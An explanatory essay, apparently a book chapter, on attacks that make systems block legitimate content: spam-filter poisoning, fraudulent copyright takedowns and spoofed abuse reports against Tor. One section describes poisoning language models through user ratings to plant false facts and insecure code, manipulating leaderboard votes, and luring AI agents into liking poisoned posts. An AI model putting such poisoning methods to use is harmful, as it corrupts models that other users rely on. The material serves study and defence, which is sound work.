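Suppose a message contains ten words like the one in the first example and nothing else that affects its score. Before the attack, it scores about 0.02, well within the range for ham. If the attacker's 100 messages contained all ten words, it scores about 0.92 and goes to the spam folder. If they contained only five of the ten, it scores a little under 0.4, and the filter labels it unsure. Nelson and colleagues treat an unsure label as nearly as bad as a block. Users must either search a separate folder for legitimate messages labeled unsure or leave all unsure messages in the inbox, including the spam.

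### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains one filter, perhaps weekly, on all its users' incoming mail, including the attacker's messages. They let the attacker write the body of a message but not its headers, and assumed the filter would always learn the attack messages as spam. Careful labelling by hand doesn't help, because the messages are unsolicited junk and people are right to mark them as spam. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, thought it unrealistic to expect any but the most sophisticated users to recognise that spam might damage their filter.

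Within these limits, the best attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's legitimate mail. Adding a word to the message doesn't change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of a message that contains it.

A *dictionary attack* trains a spam filter to block legitimate mail by filling the attack emails with a whole dictionary of words. The attacker wants so much legitimate mail to disappear that the victim switches the filter off, or at least has to search the spam folder, and sees the attacker's advertisements either way. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 messages, 39,399 of them legitimate, based on the email of the energy company Enron. They drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried two word lists: a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and the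 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the Usenet word list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. In Nelson's later version of the experiment, the figure was 37% for the Usenet list and 18% for the English dictionary. The Usenet list works better because it includes the slang and misspellings that people type. A shorter list of the 25,000 most common Usenet words still produced a rate of 19%. Nelson also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word, which reached 96%.

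The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. When the attacker sent 2% of the messages, those messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A filter could limit how many words it learns from each message, as Mason (2008) suggested in *interesting paper* on the SpamBayes mailing list. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, but real mail may be longer because the collection's compilers had removed many attachments.

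Nelson pointed out that an attacker could get around a size limit by splitting the dictionary across many shorter messages. But under a limit of 5,000 words, each 90,000-word message becomes 18 messages. For every word to appear as often as before, the attacker must send about 1,800 messages instead of 101, which is roughly 15% of the training mail. The attack is still possible under the limit, but it is much easier to notice.

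In a *focused attack*, the attacker tries to block a single message that the victim is expecting. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. If bids follow a common template, the contractor can copy its wording too. The attack messages can be ordinary in length, and the rest of the client's mail arrives much as before, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect the filter.

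In the 2008 experiment, the researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 (6%, although the paper prints 16%). When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, SpamBayes changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

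The attack was much more effective in Nelson's later experiments. SpamBayes misclassified more than 90% of the targets when the attacker knew half of each target's words and the training set of 10,000 contained 101 attack messages. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the attacker knew a fixed share of each target's words, and Nelson used only targets with more than 100 tokens. A two-line note may therefore be harder to block than a detailed bid, which gives the attacker more words to use.

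### What the two defences stop

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each message before the filter learns from it. In the version that Nelson describes, it works as follows:

1. The defender takes a pool of mail with known labels and draws three pairs of sets from it, each pair consisting of 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
2. The defender trains a small filter on each training set and records how many quiz messages it labels correctly.
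3. The defender adds the new message to each training set, trains again and records the change.
4. The defender compares the average change with the changes caused by 50 ordinary messages. If the new message does unusually large damage (more than three standard deviations below the median), the real filter never trains on it.

RONI rejected every dictionary message. In training sets of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination, SpamBayes labelled only 47% of legitimate mail as ham under the Usenet attack, compared with 95% when RONI was used. The defence works because a dictionary message affects the filtering of nearly all mail, so the damage shows up whichever messages are used to test for it.

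RONI reduces accuracy on legitimate mail only slightly. When there was no attack, it discarded about 3% of training messages, and the share of legitimate mail correctly labelled fell from about 97% to 95%. The share of spam correctly labelled rose from 80% to 87%, which suggests that some of the discarded messages had been making the filter less accurate. The extra computation is a bigger drawback, since the defender must train several extra filters for every message. RONI may also slow the filter's learning when a new kind of spam resembles legitimate mail. It also needs an initial pool of correctly labelled messages, which is a problem if the attacker has already been sending mail for months.

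Against the focused attack, RONI does poorly. The damage falls on one future message, and the quiz probably contains nothing like it. Nelson's results, again at 1% contamination of about 1,000 messages, show how often the target still got through:

| Share of the target's words the attacker knew | Targets labelled ham without RONI | Targets labelled ham with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
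| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew every word, which made the attack messages easiest to spot, RONI removed only a quarter of them.

The other defence, the *dynamic threshold*, lets the filter learn from the attack messages and then moves the cut-offs. Its reasoning is that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If every score goes up but spam still scores higher than ham, new cut-offs should separate them again. The defender splits the training mail in half, trains a filter on one half and scores the other. For each possible cut-off *t*, the defender then calculates

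*g*(*t*) = *N*<sub>S,<</sub>(*t*) / (*N*<sub>S,<</sub>(*t*) + *N*<sub>H,></sub>(*t*)),

where *N*<sub>S,<</sub>(*t*) is the number of spam messages that score below *t* and *N*<sub>H,></sub>(*t*) the number of ham messages that score above it. These are the messages on the wrong side of the cut-off. As *t* rises, more of the errors are spam and *g* goes from 0 towards 1. The defender puts the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, or, for a narrower unsure band, at 0.10 and 0.90.

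In a preliminary test, the dynamic threshold stopped the dictionary attack from sending any legitimate mail to the spam folder, though the filter marked a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attacker sent only 1% of the messages. A user would then have to sort the spam by hand, which is close to what the attacker wanted. Nelson and colleagues did not test the dynamic threshold against focused attacks, and there is little reason to expect it to work. A focused attack raises one message's spam score past the others, so any cut-off that lets that message in also admits the spam that now scores below it.

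### Did anyone do this to real filters?

People working on spam filters had argued about poisoning for years before the SpamBayes experiments. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions tended to follow commercial interest. Companies whose filters used word statistics said that poisoning didn't work, while companies selling other kinds of filter said that it did. He had a stake himself, since he worked on POPFile, another statistical filter. After reviewing the published tests, he concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

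Most of those tests, like his own new attack, were meant to get spam delivered. His attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam past a filter. He found one study of poisoning that caused false positives, a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words, or moving the score of any word an attacker could easily guess towards a neutral 0.5. That might weaken a dictionary attack, but a contractor bidding against a rival can guess the rival's product names, which are not common words.

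Graham-Cumming recommended giving spammers no feedback about which messages arrived and retraining filters regularly. Withholding feedback does nothing against the SpamBayes attacks, which don't need it, and regular retraining may make things worse, since the attack messages influence the filter through retraining. His advice was reasonable for the attacks he had reviewed, most of which tried to get spam past an already trained filter.

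His doubt that spammers would bother had better support. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, read the SpamBayes paper when it came out and said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own. Nelson was less sure. He reproduced several messages, sent to his colleagues between 2006 and 2010, that were made up of unusual or repeated words and advertised nothing. He considered them strong evidence of possible attacks on his colleagues' filter. They do look like poisoning, but he doesn't show that they made the filter block anything, and he acknowledged that nobody had observed them on the scale needed to poison Gmail, Hotmail or Yahoo Mail.

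Attackers can also exploit the buttons that let users of large email services correct the filter. According to Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen in *The War Against Spam*, Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", together with automatic classifications, to calculate a reputation score for each sender. The system immediately labelled mail from senders with a very low reputation as spam. Users' reports also helped to train the filter's rules. In principle, a crowd of accounts could report a legitimate newsletter as spam until its reputation collapsed.

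Most of the organised misuse that operators have described aims to cause false negatives, getting spam delivered rather than blocking legitimate mail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages so that their servers could keep sending for longer. The researchers' method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. These cases show that attackers will organise on a large scale to corrupt a filter through its users' feedback, but not that they have done so to block someone else's mail.

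Spammers have good reason to prefer getting their spam delivered, since a delivered advertisement can make money. Getting spam labelled as ham (legitimate mail) is also very effective. When Nelson let the attacker add messages labelled as ham to the training mail, controlling 1% of that mail was enough to get more than 80% of the attacker's later spam past the "spam" label or into the inbox.

False-positive attacks would also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues say that many users rarely check their spam folders to report mistakes. A user who gets unwanted mail sees it at once, but a client whose filter has hidden a bid may assume that the contractor never sent one. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that victims could see.

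Bursztein describes attackers using feedback against legitimate content outside email, a practice he calls "feedback weaponization". In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a post from a black-market forum about using Google to take out a competitor. He advises services to assume that someone will turn any feedback system against innocent people, and to judge whether a report is authentic and combine it with other signals before imposing a penalty.

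For filters that train on feedback, Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Securelist likewise advises against letting a small group of users or network addresses supply most of the training data. Bursztein also recommends running a new version of the filter beside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a fixed "golden" set of examples. These last two checks resemble RONI applied to a whole retraining instead of a single message. They should catch a dictionary attack, but they share RONI's weakness, because a golden set that contains nothing like the rival's bid won't reveal that the filter now blocks it.

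### Feedback that trains language models

Companies that run chatbots also collect ratings from users and train on some of them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user with no special access could plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits in a model that trained on ratings, and that the changes affected its answers to other people. Many developers had regarded training on ratings as fairly safe, because a user can rate only what the model has written, and one person's ratings should have little effect among everyone else's.

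The attacker can't give the false answer a thumbs-up until the model writes it. Hillel and colleagues asked the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and rewarded the false one whenever it came up. A simplified calculation shows why an even chance works well. If the model gives the false answer with probability *p*, the attacker can reward it in a share *p* of attempts. Each reward has an effect roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, since an answer the model already gives every time can't become more likely. The expected effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. The attacker also includes the question that other users are likely to ask, so that the model associates the false answer with that question and not just with the random choice.

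The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. The researchers first wrote the poisoned examples themselves to measure the most damage ratings could do. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a provider that checked only general ability would have missed the attack. The realistic attack, which used only prompts and ratings, also worked, using hundreds of interactions. It succeeded with two common training methods, one based on single ratings and one on comparisons between pairs of answers.

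An attacker could presumably use the same technique to reward a model for refusing harmless questions about a particular company or medicine, which would be a false-positive attack. Hillel and colleagues did not test this. Planting refusals directly in a model's fine-tuning data is a different attack that requires more access.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to a large commercial service, where one person could hardly supply 10% of the ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence from other poisoning research that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a large service's size would protect it less than its operators might expect. A limit on examples per user would force the attacker to spread hundreds of ratings over many accounts. That is a real obstacle for a lone prankster, but less of one for groups like the webmail spammers, who had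 hijacked accounts in bulk.

Attackers can also use votes on language models to damage a competitor without changing any model. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time and vote against it each time. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes could change the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add protections. The attack resembles the one-star campaign against CNN's app, although it lowers a model's ranking rather than blocking it. It also shows that hiding a model's name is a poor defence when the attacker can recognise its style.

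Limits on accounts are designed for attackers who control the accounts that give the feedback. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require this control, aimed at AI agents that read and "like" posts on a platform whose recommendations depend on those likes. The attacker publishes posts designed to win the agents' approval in five stages, each of which makes the agents more likely to see the next. In experiments with 200 poisoned posts, most of the models tested liked the poisoned posts more often than clean ones. The likes came from the victims' own accounts, so a search for hijacked or fake accounts would not have detected the attack.

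Some researchers are trying to calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm that poisoned feedback can do, even if the attacker watches the system learn and adapts the attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies this approach to a reward model, the component that learns from human ratings which answers to prefer. The test used a simple linear reward model that scored features extracted by BERT, an older language model. The guarantee does not yet extend to the much larger models that companies train on their users' ratings.

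## False copyright notices that remove lawful pages

A single false takedown notice can remove a lawful page, because the service that hosts or lists the page usually removes it before hearing from its owner. Poisoning a spam filter, by comparison, may take hundreds of planted messages. In the United States, the takedown procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Google and YouTube apply it to material from around the world, so a false notice under American law can remove a Finnish newspaper's articles from search results.

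### How notice and takedown works

Section 512 protects an online service from paying damages for its users' infringements if the service cooperates with copyright owners. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure:

1. The sender submits a signed notice that identifies the copyrighted work and the material to remove, and gives contact details. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears under penalty of perjury to be acting for the copyright owner.
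2. The service must remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its protection.
3. The service tells the user who posted the material.
4. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user must also give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of a US federal court.
5. The service restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the sender has sued the user by then.
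6. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damages, costs and lawyers' fees.

A copyright notice requires a narrower oath than a counter-notice. Senders swear only that they represent the owner, so an agent who works for a film studio doesn't commit perjury by wrongly claiming that a page contains the studio's film. A user who files a counter-notice must swear that they believe the page was removed by mistake or misidentification.

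The service has little incentive to question the notice. It may legally ignore one but then risks losing its protection, and US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Removing a lawful page costs the service much less, because most of the harm falls on the page's owner. Suppose the service loses $10 in business and goodwill by removing a lawful page, and expects to lose $10,000 by leaving an infringing one up. By the threshold formula given earlier, it should remove any page that is more than about 0.1% likely to infringe.

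The waiting period gives a genuine copyright owner time to go to court, but it also lets an attacker keep a lawful page offline for two weeks with a few minutes' work. If a false notice removes a shop's page on 1 December and the shop replies the same day, the page can't return under this timetable until the middle of the month.

Websites that disappear from search results are in an even weaker position. The law's timetable for restoring material, as worded, covers only material that a service hosts for its users. A search engine links to other people's pages, so the law sets no date by which it must restore a link. Google accepts counter-notices anyway. Helsinki Times (2026) reported in October that false notices had kept articles from its own and affiliated sites out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue.

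### Google's suit over T-shirt shops

On 13 November 2023, Google sued two men it believed lived in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, for trying to remove competitors' T-shirt shops from its search results. Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that they had opened at least 65 Google accounts and sent thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were also fraudulent.

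The notices were crude. The senders claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams, and sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google still temporarily removed a significant number of the pages. Google said it checked notices using both human review and automation, but often had to rely on senders' claims because it received requests to remove more than 600 million web addresses each year. The 117,000 known targets equal about 0.02% of that number.

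The harm was concentrated on a few victims. Between August and December 2022, the senders targeted more than 35,000 pages belonging to one large advertiser. The advertiser's traffic fell during the Christmas shopping season, and Google estimated that it lost more than $5 million in sales. Google lost between $2 million and $3 million in related revenue. That loss gave Google a reason to investigate that it would not have had for a small shop that bought no advertising.

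The defendants never responded to the lawsuit, so Google's allegations were never tested at trial. On 27 September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) and permanently barred the men from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reported that Google asked for no money and that the order was unlikely to have much effect on other scammers. The order may not stop these two men either, if they were able to open 65 accounts under false names before.

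### Extortion and impersonation on YouTube

Besides removing the material, YouTube gives a "strike" to a user who receives a copyright notice and doesn't formally contest it, and it generally closes the accounts of people with more than two strikes. The law encourages this because a service must have a policy for removing repeat infringers to keep its legal protection.

Christopher Brady, of Omaha, Nebraska, used strikes to demand money. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), he sent false notices in January 2019 against two videos on each of two Minecraft channels. He offered to withdraw the strikes on one channel, ObbyRaidz, for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatened a third strike if its owner refused. He demanded $300, or $200 in bitcoin, from the owner of the other channel, Kenzo, which had more than 60,000 subscribers.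 YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to him, but it discovered the scheme only after his victims spoke about it publicly.

Brady appears to have sent his next notices for a different purpose, to get someone's home address. In the summer of 2019, he sent four against the channel of a user he had been arguing with online. The user replied with a counter-notice, which had to include his home address, and YouTube passed it on to Brady as the law requires. Six days later, the user said that he had been the victim of "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible. If so, Brady got the address he needed through the legal remedy for a false notice.

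YouTube sued Brady on 19 August 2019 and settled within two months. Brady paid $25,000 (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*) and publicly admitted to sending dozens of false notices. YouTube planned to give the money to a nonprofit that supports online creators (Tubefilter, 2019). Brady also agreed to an injunction that bars him from sending false notices and from hiding his identity when using Google's services (YouTube, *Stipulation for Entry of Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, 2019).

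In 2022, Nicholas Minor created email accounts to pose as an employee of Bungie, the maker of *Destiny 2*, and sent YouTube 96 false copyright notices against fans' videos and some of Bungie's own. Bungie encourages players to post videos of the game but removes those that break its rules. It had earlier sent YouTube a notice about a video that had been on Minor's channel for eight years. Minor thought that notice was fraudulent, but he could not get an explanation from YouTube or get his video back. He later said he wanted to draw attention to the lack of transparency in the takedown process.

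YouTube removed the videos, and some players blamed Bungie. The company had to find the sender to clear its name. Minor's own channel had received one of the fake notices, and he had answered it with a counter-notice. The disclosure rule that may have exposed Brady's victim applied here too, and it helped to identify Minor. TorrentFreak's *Digital Trails* (2022) reports that the counter-notice contained his real name, an address in California and an email address that matched his *Destiny* account.

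Minor admitted sending the notices and did not oppose Bungie's request for judgment. In March 2024, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington found in its *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024) that he had violated section 512(f). The two sides then agreed on damages of $8.1 million, or $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. The figure is a poor guide to what other victims could win, because it came from an agreement rather than a judge's estimate of the harm, and section 512(f) provides only for damages the victim actually suffered.

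### The copied, back-dated article

To make a false notice more convincing, people who want a news story removed from search results copy the article to a blog or a fake news site and date the copy earlier than the original. They then file the notice with a search engine, claiming that the copy is the original and that the newspaper stole it. YouTube calls someone who uses the same trick on videos a "backdater".

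The method works because checking the claim can make it look stronger. A reviewer who opens both pages finds the same text, and the fake appears to be older. A search engine's own record of when it first saw each page is better evidence, because the attacker can't change it by editing a date on a blog. But this record can also mislead if the search engine was slow to find a small newspaper's article.

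Google sends copies of takedown notices to an archive called Lumen. In 2022, Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari described almost 34,000 notices that appeared to belong to an organised campaign of this kind. The targets included reporting on alleged crime and corruption.

Journalists continued to lose pages from search results in 2026. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) described how an article about a firm that sells help with search rankings briefly disappeared. In June, Ponsford reported in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (2026) that Google had removed another of his trade newspaper's stories about a company called Clickout Media. Waugh wrote in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (2026) that Google was removing thousands of articles because of spurious requests.

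The articles stay on the newspapers' own websites, so regular readers may notice nothing. But people who search for the company or person in the story no longer find it, and they are often the readers the sender most wants to keep away. Southern (2026), in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google*, pointed out that Google can remove a page from its results before the dispute is resolved. A sender who needs a story hidden only until a contract is signed or an election is over can therefore succeed even if Google later restores the link.

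Automation has also made notices easier to send. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, complained that companies paid to look for infringement were using AI to send notices in bulk. It received 838 unusable reports from one such company, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025, many of them about material that did not exist. Automattic suspected that clients paid for each report, valid or not. If so, these were probably not false-positive attacks, because the senders wanted fees rather than removals. But they took up time that staff might otherwise have spent examining genuine notices or answering wronged users.

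In October 2026, YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's video of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns, a case retold in Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov Records, which sells a tool for filing copyright claims automatically, had used an automated claim to tell YouTube that her recording belonged to it. YouTube also gave her channel a strike and rejected two appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, saying the video had earned no money and attracted no views, although it had 125,000 views. The tool may have made a mistake, but Shokin had no way to correct it until the press became involved.

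### How many notices are false?

The best-known independent study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, which Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published in 2016. They randomly sampled about 1,800 of the more than 108 million requests in the Lumen archive from a six-month period in 2013. Most were automated requests to Google's web search. The researchers compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted. In about 4% of cases the two plainly did not match, which would mean some 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. Nearly 30% were of clearly questionable validity, for reasons such as a missing element or possible fair use, the rule that allows some unauthorised copying for purposes like criticism.

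Questionable requests are not necessarily false, and probably few of these were deliberate attacks. The sample is also too old to describe today's notices. The researchers found a higher share of questionable requests in a separate study of Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent more of the notices. About 70% of the requests in that study raised serious questions, although one sender accounted for more than half of the sample. Without her requests, the share was still over a third.

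YouTube's detailed report for July to December 2023 allows a direct comparison of abuse across three tools for requesting copyright removals. It counts a request as abusive if YouTube's reviewers rejected it as a likely false claim of ownership. Anyone can use the public webform, but YouTube limits access to the other two tools.

| Channel | Requests rejected as likely abuse | Removals that led to a counter-notice |
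|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.5% |

The public webform's abuse rate was still above 6% in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Users sent about 267,000 counter-notices that year, disputing 9.9% of the webform's removals. The webform must therefore have removed about 2.7 million videos. At a 6% abuse rate, reviewers would have caught more than 160,000 abusive requests.

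These numbers are a reason to restrict access to powerful tools, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds. YouTube counts a false notice as abuse only if its staff recognise that it is false. Brady's first notices led to removals, so they would have looked like successful copyright enforcement until his victims went public. The zero for the Enterprise Webform may mean that its users are honest, that reviewers trust them more, or both.

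Counter-notices are just as hard to interpret. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of them to the sender of the original notice and rejected 75.8%. Some rejected counter-notices gave no valid reason, and in one of YouTube's examples the user thought that crediting the copyright owner was enough. Others lacked a legally required detail such as a home address, which a person might have good reasons to withhold.

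More than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube in 2025 went through a different system, Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with reference files from approved copyright owners. It made 2.5 billion claims that year. In over 90% of them, the owner chose to leave the video up and earn money from it. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who lost and appealed won three-quarters of their appeals.

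Uploaders therefore overturned more than 8 million claims in the first round alone. Some of these claims may have been valid, because an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. The low rate of disputes also doesn't prove that the other claims were right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that many creators are afraid to dispute a claim because they might lose their channel. Someone who earns a living from videos may sensibly give up the income from one video to protect the rest.

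Copyright owners reply that false notices are rare compared with real infringement. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar counted 5.25 billion web addresses reported to Google between January and late November 2026, many of them on sites that distribute pirated books. The law professor Bruce Boyden reported in 2013 that the major film studios had sent notices about some 25 million addresses in six months and had received only eight counter-notices. The US Copyright Office concluded in its 2020 review that the system had become unbalanced, to the disadvantage of copyright owners. They have to report the same works repeatedly, and an infringer who sends a counter-notice can force them either to sue or to let the material return.

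A company's acceptance rate, even a high one, doesn't show how often copyright owners' requests are wrong. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the addresses in the requests its search engine, Bing, processed in the first half of 2026, but that figure leaves out requests rejected in a preliminary check, and it only measures how often Microsoft agreed with the sender. Over the same period, Reddit removed only about 55% of the items that copyright owners reported, according to Van der Sar in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. The two companies receive different kinds of complaint, so the gap doesn't show that Bing is careless.

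Copyright owners are probably right that most notices concern real infringement, but false notices can still be a serious problem for the people attackers target. If only 1 in 1,000 of the web addresses reported to Google in 2026 were lawful, that would be more than 5 million addresses.

### Why section 512(f) deters so few senders

Section 512(f) makes senders liable only for misrepresentations they know to be false. In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song. In the leading case that followed, *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it also held that a sender who honestly believes the material infringes is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable, so the victim has to prove what the sender actually believed.

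*Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, a legal commentary, calls this requirement "typically insurmountable" and attributes Bungie's easy win to Minor's admissions. The standard mostly protects careless senders, including those who let software write notices that nobody reads, although at least one court has allowed a claim against a sender of automated notices to go ahead. Someone who falsely claims to be Taylor Swift can't plead an honest mistake. For a plaintiff suing a deliberate attacker like this, finding the person and making the lawsuit worth its cost are harder than meeting the requirement.

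A copyright owner who sues can often claim statutory damages, fixed by law within a range, without proving a loss, but EFF points out that the victim of a false notice has to prove the extent of the harm. For a blogger, the harm may be a few hours' lost work. After Straight Pride UK used a false notice to remove a post by the blogger Oliver Hotham, he and Automattic won a default judgment. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court awarded $960 for Hotham's lost work and time, $1,860 for the time of Automattic's employees and $22,264 for lawyers' fees. The fees were almost 90% of the total, and the winners still had to collect the money from a defendant that had not appeared in court.

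Damages awards remain rare. *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists earlier cases under headings such as "Another 512(f) Claim Fails" and "A Rare Damages Award". Google, YouTube and Bungie could pay for investigators and lawyers, and none faced a defendant who contested the case to the end. Google's opponents never appeared, Brady settled and Minor confessed. A small shop delisted by an anonymous sender abroad has none of these advantages.

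### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025, the Take It Down Act created a second notice system in the United States, with a much shorter deadline. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing them. After a valid request from the person depicted, or someone acting for them, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

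A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image and a statement of good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The Act doesn't require an oath and has no counter-notice procedure or equivalent of section 512(f). A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability, but one that misses the deadline for a genuine request risks a penalty. Platforms therefore have even more reason than under the DMCA to remove an image before checking the request.

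EFF and other civil-liberties groups warned that people would use the system to remove lawful material, including journalism and consensual adult images. Their concern grew in March 2025, when President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse and had long wanted it made a crime, also objected that the removal provision lacked safeguards against false complaints.

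The argument for fast removal is stronger for intimate images than for copyrighted work. An intimate image can spread too widely to be removed within hours, and money does little to repair the harm. A counter-notice process copied from the DMCA could also return the image to public view after two weeks unless the victim went to court. A platform could instead keep a disputed image offline while a person reviewed it, and restore it quickly if it turned out to be a news photograph. The Act permits such an appeal but doesn't require one. It also doesn't require platforms to suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices, as the EU's Digital Services Act does.

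## False abuse reports against accounts and servers

An abuse report asks a company to act against an account or server for breaking its rules. Unlike a copyright notice, it usually requires no oath or claim of ownership, so almost anyone can send one, and so can software. In October 2024, an attacker tricked such software into sending complaints about Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website by routing traffic through several volunteer-run servers called relays.

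### The attack on Tor

According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the first complaints came on 20 October. They accused Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, of scanning other people's networks for open ports. Relay operators soon received similar complaints through hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. None of the accused servers had scanned anything.

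Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address and a destination address. Routers need only the destination to deliver it, just as a letter with a false return address still arrives. To open an ordinary connection, a computer first sends a short packet called a SYN. The recipient replies to the source address with a number that the sender must acknowledge. If the source address is false, the reply goes to the real owner of that address, and the forger would have to guess the number from about 4.3 billion possibilities. A forger therefore can't normally log in to anything this way, but can make it look as if someone else's server tried to.

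The attack deceived a different party at each step:

1. The attacker sent SYN packets to many machines across the internet, using the relays' addresses as the source. The packets went to port 22, which administrators use for remote login.
2. Monitoring systems mistook the relays for intruders and automatically sent complaints to the companies hosting them.
3. Some hosting companies forwarded the complaints to the relays' operators. Others believed them and suspended the servers.
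4. Operators who received a warning had reason to fear that someone had broken into their servers, and went looking for an intrusion that had not happened.

The complaints came from security firms and network owners, so the attacker never had to contact a hosting company. These complainants had real logs and probably believed what they were reporting. A penalty for knowingly false statements, like the one in American copyright law, would not have applied to them.

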